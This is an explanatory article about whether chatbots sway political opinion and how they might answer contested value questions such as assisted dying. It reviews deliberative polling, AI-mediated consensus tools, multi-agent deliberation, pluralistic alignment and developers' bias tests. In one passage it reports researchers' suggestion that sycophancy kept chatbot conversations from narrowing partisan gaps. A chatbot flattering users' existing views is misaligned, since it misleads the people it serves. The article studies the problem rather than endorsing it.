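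Paid participants also behave differently from the public. Long conversations full of information changed the most minds in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who point out that few people may choose to have such conversations in their own time.

Suppose the 8% of US adults who used chatbots for information about the midterms each shifted 10 points in the same direction after a conversation, and 4 points of that shift remained a month later. At that point, the average opinion of all adults would have moved by about 0.3 points. This rough estimate is generous, because it assumes that ordinary chatbots are as persuasive as ones told to persuade.

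The estimate could still be too low, because it counts only one conversation, while regular users have hundreds, and leaves out the AI summaries that most Americans now see in search results. Even a shift of 0.3 points could decide a very close election. But if models rarely change anyone's politics, that should reassure the critics, and it also means models can't do much to reunite a divided public, which should disappoint the optimists.

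It is difficult to run an experiment that follows people for months as they talk to both their friends and a chatbot. Grisold and Schneider (2026) used a simulation instead, in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*. Language models played the people in 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. In some discussions, the simulated people also consulted a chatbot.

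Having information about a person's background made the chatbot more influential when it agreed or disagreed with them, but not when it stayed neutral. A neutral chatbot had more effect in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because people in the similar groups would otherwise have heard only their own opinions.

Grisold and Schneider offer these results as hypotheses, and the results face the same objection as Burn-Murdoch's experiment with simulated users. The second hypothesis would be fairly easy to test on real people. A researcher could recruit some groups of friends who agree about politics and some who don't, give half the groups of each kind a neutral chatbot for several months, and ask everyone privately for their opinions before and after.

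## What would be a better answer on questions of value?

Researchers disagree about what neutrality requires of a chatbot when no fact can settle a question. On assisted dying, for example, evidence can show how many people ask for it where it is legal and whether doctors follow the rules, but not whether a dying person's wish to choose the time of death outweighs the risk that other patients will feel pressure to do the same. Checking replies for accuracy can rule out those that contain false claims, but it can't show which of two honest replies with opposite conclusions is better.

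Suppose a poll finds that 60% of a country's adults want to legalise assisted dying for terminally ill people, 30% are against and 10% are undecided. When someone asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal, it could try to meet any of four standards.

| Standard | A reply that might meet it |
|---|---|
| The majority's present view | Yes |
| The view people would hold after information and discussion | Yes, but only with a second doctor's approval and a waiting period |
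| A statement that both sides accept | Nobody should die in avoidable pain, and nobody should feel pressure to die |
| A fair account with no verdict | The main positions and the reasons for each |

### The majority's present view

The best argument for following the majority is that it counts everyone equally. No expert or company decides whose reasons are good enough, and anyone can check the model's answer against a poll.

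The main objection is that people may have given the question little thought. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* argues that conventional polls represent "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines", because people have little reason to study public issues. Some of the 60% might think assisted dying means switching off life support.

A chatbot that always said yes would also not tell its users why 30% of the country disagrees. If many users adopted its answer, the next poll would partly measure the chatbot's influence. A chatbot with users in many countries would have to choose which country's majority to follow.

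### The view people would hold after discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. It works as follows:

1. Pollsters question a random, representative sample of people.
2. They invite members of the sample to meet for a weekend and send them balanced briefing materials.
3. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and put their questions to experts and politicians who disagree with one another.
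4. The participants answer the original questions again.

The two sets of answers can differ greatly. In a 2010 poll in London, support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40% to 51%. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

News can also change opinions between the two surveys, so some researchers question a control group that doesn't take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American poll from October 2025 that did this. The effect of deliberation is then:

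effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

If support for assisted dying rose from 60% to 68% among participants and from 60% to 63% in the control group, deliberation would account for 5 of the 8 points. The samples are often small. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports on an event with 175 registered voters, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7 points. Changes in opinion are usually easier to measure than the level of support, because the same people answer before and after deliberating.

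An advantage of this standard is that nobody needs to agree beforehand which way opinion should move. But the organisers choose the briefing materials and the experts, and a panel of hospice doctors might lead people to a different conclusion from a panel of disability campaigners. What everyone else would have concluded had they taken part is also hypothetical. And on most questions, a chatbot would have no deliberative poll to consult.

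A conversation with a chatbot might still move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this with 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. About three-quarters of the 4,088 participants discussed some of the proposals with one of six models, and the rest talked to a model about travel.

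Proposals that had gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the chatbot conversations. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10, but the gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, though they didn't test this. It may also matter that people in a deliberative poll have to listen to someone who disagrees with them.

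A chatbot can also help people find out what a real assembly decided. *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance* (Sarabi, 2025) describes a chat tool that answered questions about the recommendations of France's Citizens' Convention on the End of Life. Readers could check its answers against the recommendations themselves.

### Why agreement among models is not deliberation

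Where no assembly has met, developers could have several models discuss the question instead. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, using leading models from five developers. The agents held a discussion in 1,320 of the 1,980 runs. In the other 660, they only answered the survey twice, which showed how much their answers changed without discussion.

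The agents argued politely and gave reasons. They scored 2.94 out of 4 on a measure of these qualities, close to the 2.98 scored by people in a European deliberative poll. But people can discuss something courteously without learning from one another, so Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies.

For this index, participants rate a list of considerations, such as "doctors should never hasten death", and rank several policies. Researchers then take each pair of participants and calculate the correlation between their ratings, C, and between their policy rankings, P:

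index = 1 − 2 × average of |C − P|

The index is high when people with similar concerns favour similar policies and people with different concerns favour different ones. Suppose two people's ratings of concerns have a correlation of 0.5, but their policy rankings have a correlation of only 0.2. The index for this pair is 0.4. If they discover during the discussion that they want the same safeguards, and the correlation between their rankings rises to 0.4, the index rises to 0.8, even though they could still disagree about whether to legalise assisted dying.

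The index rose by about 0.10 on average in the human assemblies, but by only 0.03 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The agents did best on practical questions, such as one about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their index fell on some ethical disputes, such as how the Swedish city of Uppsala should deal with begging.

The agents also had few differences to resolve. Before the discussions, their survey answers were on average about a third as far apart as people's. People moved slightly closer together during deliberation, while the agents moved slightly apart. If five agents all favour assisted dying after a discussion, they may have already agreed before it began.

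Agents did converge in the experiment by Fadel and colleagues, but the researchers had assigned them opposing opinions. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner also gave agents differing viewpoints, drawn from real participants' answers. These agents started further apart than people do, but their index did not improve. Agreement in the human assemblies grew more on policies than on considerations, while agreement among the agents grew only on considerations, as if they were adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions.

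The results for individual topics are uncertain because there were only 12 topics. Models trained specifically to deliberate might do better. Flechtner still sees a role for models in summarising information, translating and prompting people to think about points they have missed, as long as people do the deliberating.

### A statement that both sides accept

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that looks for wording a divided group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

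1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The program holds an election using the predicted rankings and selects the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements, and the winner goes back to the group.
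6. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The election compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose two of five people rank "legalise it" first and "keep the ban" last, two rank them the other way round, and all four put a compromise second. The fifth person puts the compromise first. The compromise then beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, although only one person likes it best. But if three people ranked "legalise it" first, it would win however strongly the other two objected. The voting method therefore doesn't guarantee a statement that both sides accept. Community Notes is stricter, because a note needs support from people with different viewpoints.

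To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and had one member of each write statements for the others. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. The researchers also left the critiques out of this test. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. In other groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time.

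The discussions also changed some opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Average agreement rose by about 8 points. Since one person changing sides can add 40 points, this equals one such change in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups that only read each other's opinions. But it rose when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from the procedure rather than from AI.

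The statements included minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and the researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though this rise could have been due to chance.

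The best argument for this standard is that people who disagree often still need to act together. Critics doubt that the Habermas Machine gets them to deliberate. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that participants never talk to each other and that the study did not measure whether they came to trust or respect one another. Flechtner adds that people's ratings can't show whether they found common ground through reasoning or the model found wording that nobody minded. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

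The wording can also be too general to be useful. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) studied Polis, a platform that groups people by how they vote on short comments and picks out the comments each group supports. A Dutch civic association stopped using it after one trial because the association could see no connection between the comments labelled as consensus. Connor expects that adding language models would produce "widely acceptable, generic statements" and an illusion of agreement.

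Both sides of the assisted dying debate could accept that nobody should die in avoidable pain. That agreement might persuade a parliament to spend more on palliative care, but it wouldn't settle whether to change the law. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a consensus, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Such a statement could be valuable, but it would be closer to a fair account of the positions than to an answer.

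The system also has two practical weaknesses. It doesn't check facts, so if all five participants misunderstand the current law, their statement may repeat the mistake. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the model used to predict rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The program would then count votes that these people would not have cast.

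### A fair account with no verdict

A chatbot can set out the positions and leave the decision to the user. This respects the user's judgement, and people on both sides can learn from the same reply. Many chatbots already do this when asked about abortion.

The main objection is that someone has to decide which positions to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures:

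coverage = positions in both the reply and the reference list / positions in the reference list

validity = positions in both the reply and the reference list / positions in the reply

Suppose a list based on a survey contains five positions on assisted dying, and a reply presents four positions, three of which are on the list. The reply's coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. Both scores depend on who made the list. If doctors made it and left out religious objections, a reply that included those objections would score lower on validity.

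A reply can also create false balance by presenting a weakly supported claim as the equal of a well-supported one. A reply about assisted dying can reasonably present opposing moral views side by side, but it may also include factual claims. If thorough inspections found that doctors had followed the rules in 99% of cases, it would be misleading to write that "some say doctors follow the rules and others say they don't". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) therefore uses different standards of neutrality for factual questions, "should" questions and requests to argue one side, and treats false equivalence as a failure.

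### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. A fair account of every reasonable position is an example of Overton pluralism. In steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a viewpoint when asked, such as that of a hospice nurse who opposes assisted dying. In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

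The three kinds have different uses. Someone trying to make up their mind needs the range, a student preparing for a debate needs one side, and a researcher simulating a survey needs the distribution. But the range depends on what counts as reasonable, a steerable model may reduce a group to a stereotype, and a model that matches a population will reproduce its prejudices, as Santurkar and colleagues warned.

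One reply can't be pluralistic in all three ways. With the poll figures above, a distributionally pluralistic model would answer "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 30% and "undecided" 10%. Each of those replies leaves out the other positions, so none has Overton pluralism. If the model gave everyone the full range, it would never give the plain "yes" that 60% of people give. The debating student asked for one side, so neither the full range nor an answer drawn at random from the population would meet that request.

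A system can still combine these approaches. It might present the range of views by default and argue one side when a user asks. It could also include poll figures in its summary, so that the user learns how opinion is distributed without the system drawing an answer from that distribution. Sorensen and colleagues suggest correcting false balance by stating how much support each position has, though popular support is not evidence that a factual claim is true.

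The conflict also affects how researchers score models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a benchmark that measures whether a reply matches an individual user's opinion. This benchmark often favoured replies that took one side over replies that covered several. The researchers changed the scoring to check whether the user's view appeared anywhere in the reply, which rewards replies that cover more views. Developers could therefore make the same model look better or worse by choosing a different definition of pluralism.

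### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". Anthropic trains Claude to present information without suggesting that users need to change their minds. Anthropic measures political bias with pairs of prompts that make requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For instance, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of assisted dying and the other for an essay against it.

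*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models' neutrality with prompts in several languages. A second model compared each pair of replies, such as an essay in favour of a position and an essay against it, for even-handedness. It then rated each reply for how fully it complied with the request and how much it hedged. If the essay in favour is confident and the essay against is full of caveats, the tested model has treated the two sides differently. Models' neutrality shifted with the language of the prompt, so a model that scores well in English may not do so in other languages.

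Two equally empty replies can also look even-handed. In a check on 250 prompts reported in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) therefore scores helpfulness as well as neutrality, and marks down replies that list facts about both sides and conclude only that the debate continues. A reply on assisted dying could avoid such an empty conclusion without recommending a law, by explaining which disagreements better evidence might resolve and which depend on how people weigh choice against protection.

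Paired prompts are also poorly suited to detecting false balance. If one user asked for an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism and another for one claiming that they don't, a model that wrote two equally persuasive essays would get a perfect score for treating them alike. The test also compares only two sides, so it could leave out intermediate views, such as allowing assisted dying for terminal cancer but not for chronic illness.

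Even-handedness may also depend on how much information the model has. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models handle information about political parties. Under normal conditions, scores for German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. When the relevant information was missing, one model, Qwen, scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other parties. A test that covers only well-documented positions would not reveal this gap.

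Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Developers could still make their tests more informative by including pairs of prompts where the evidence clearly favours one side, and marking down models that treat both sides alike in those cases.
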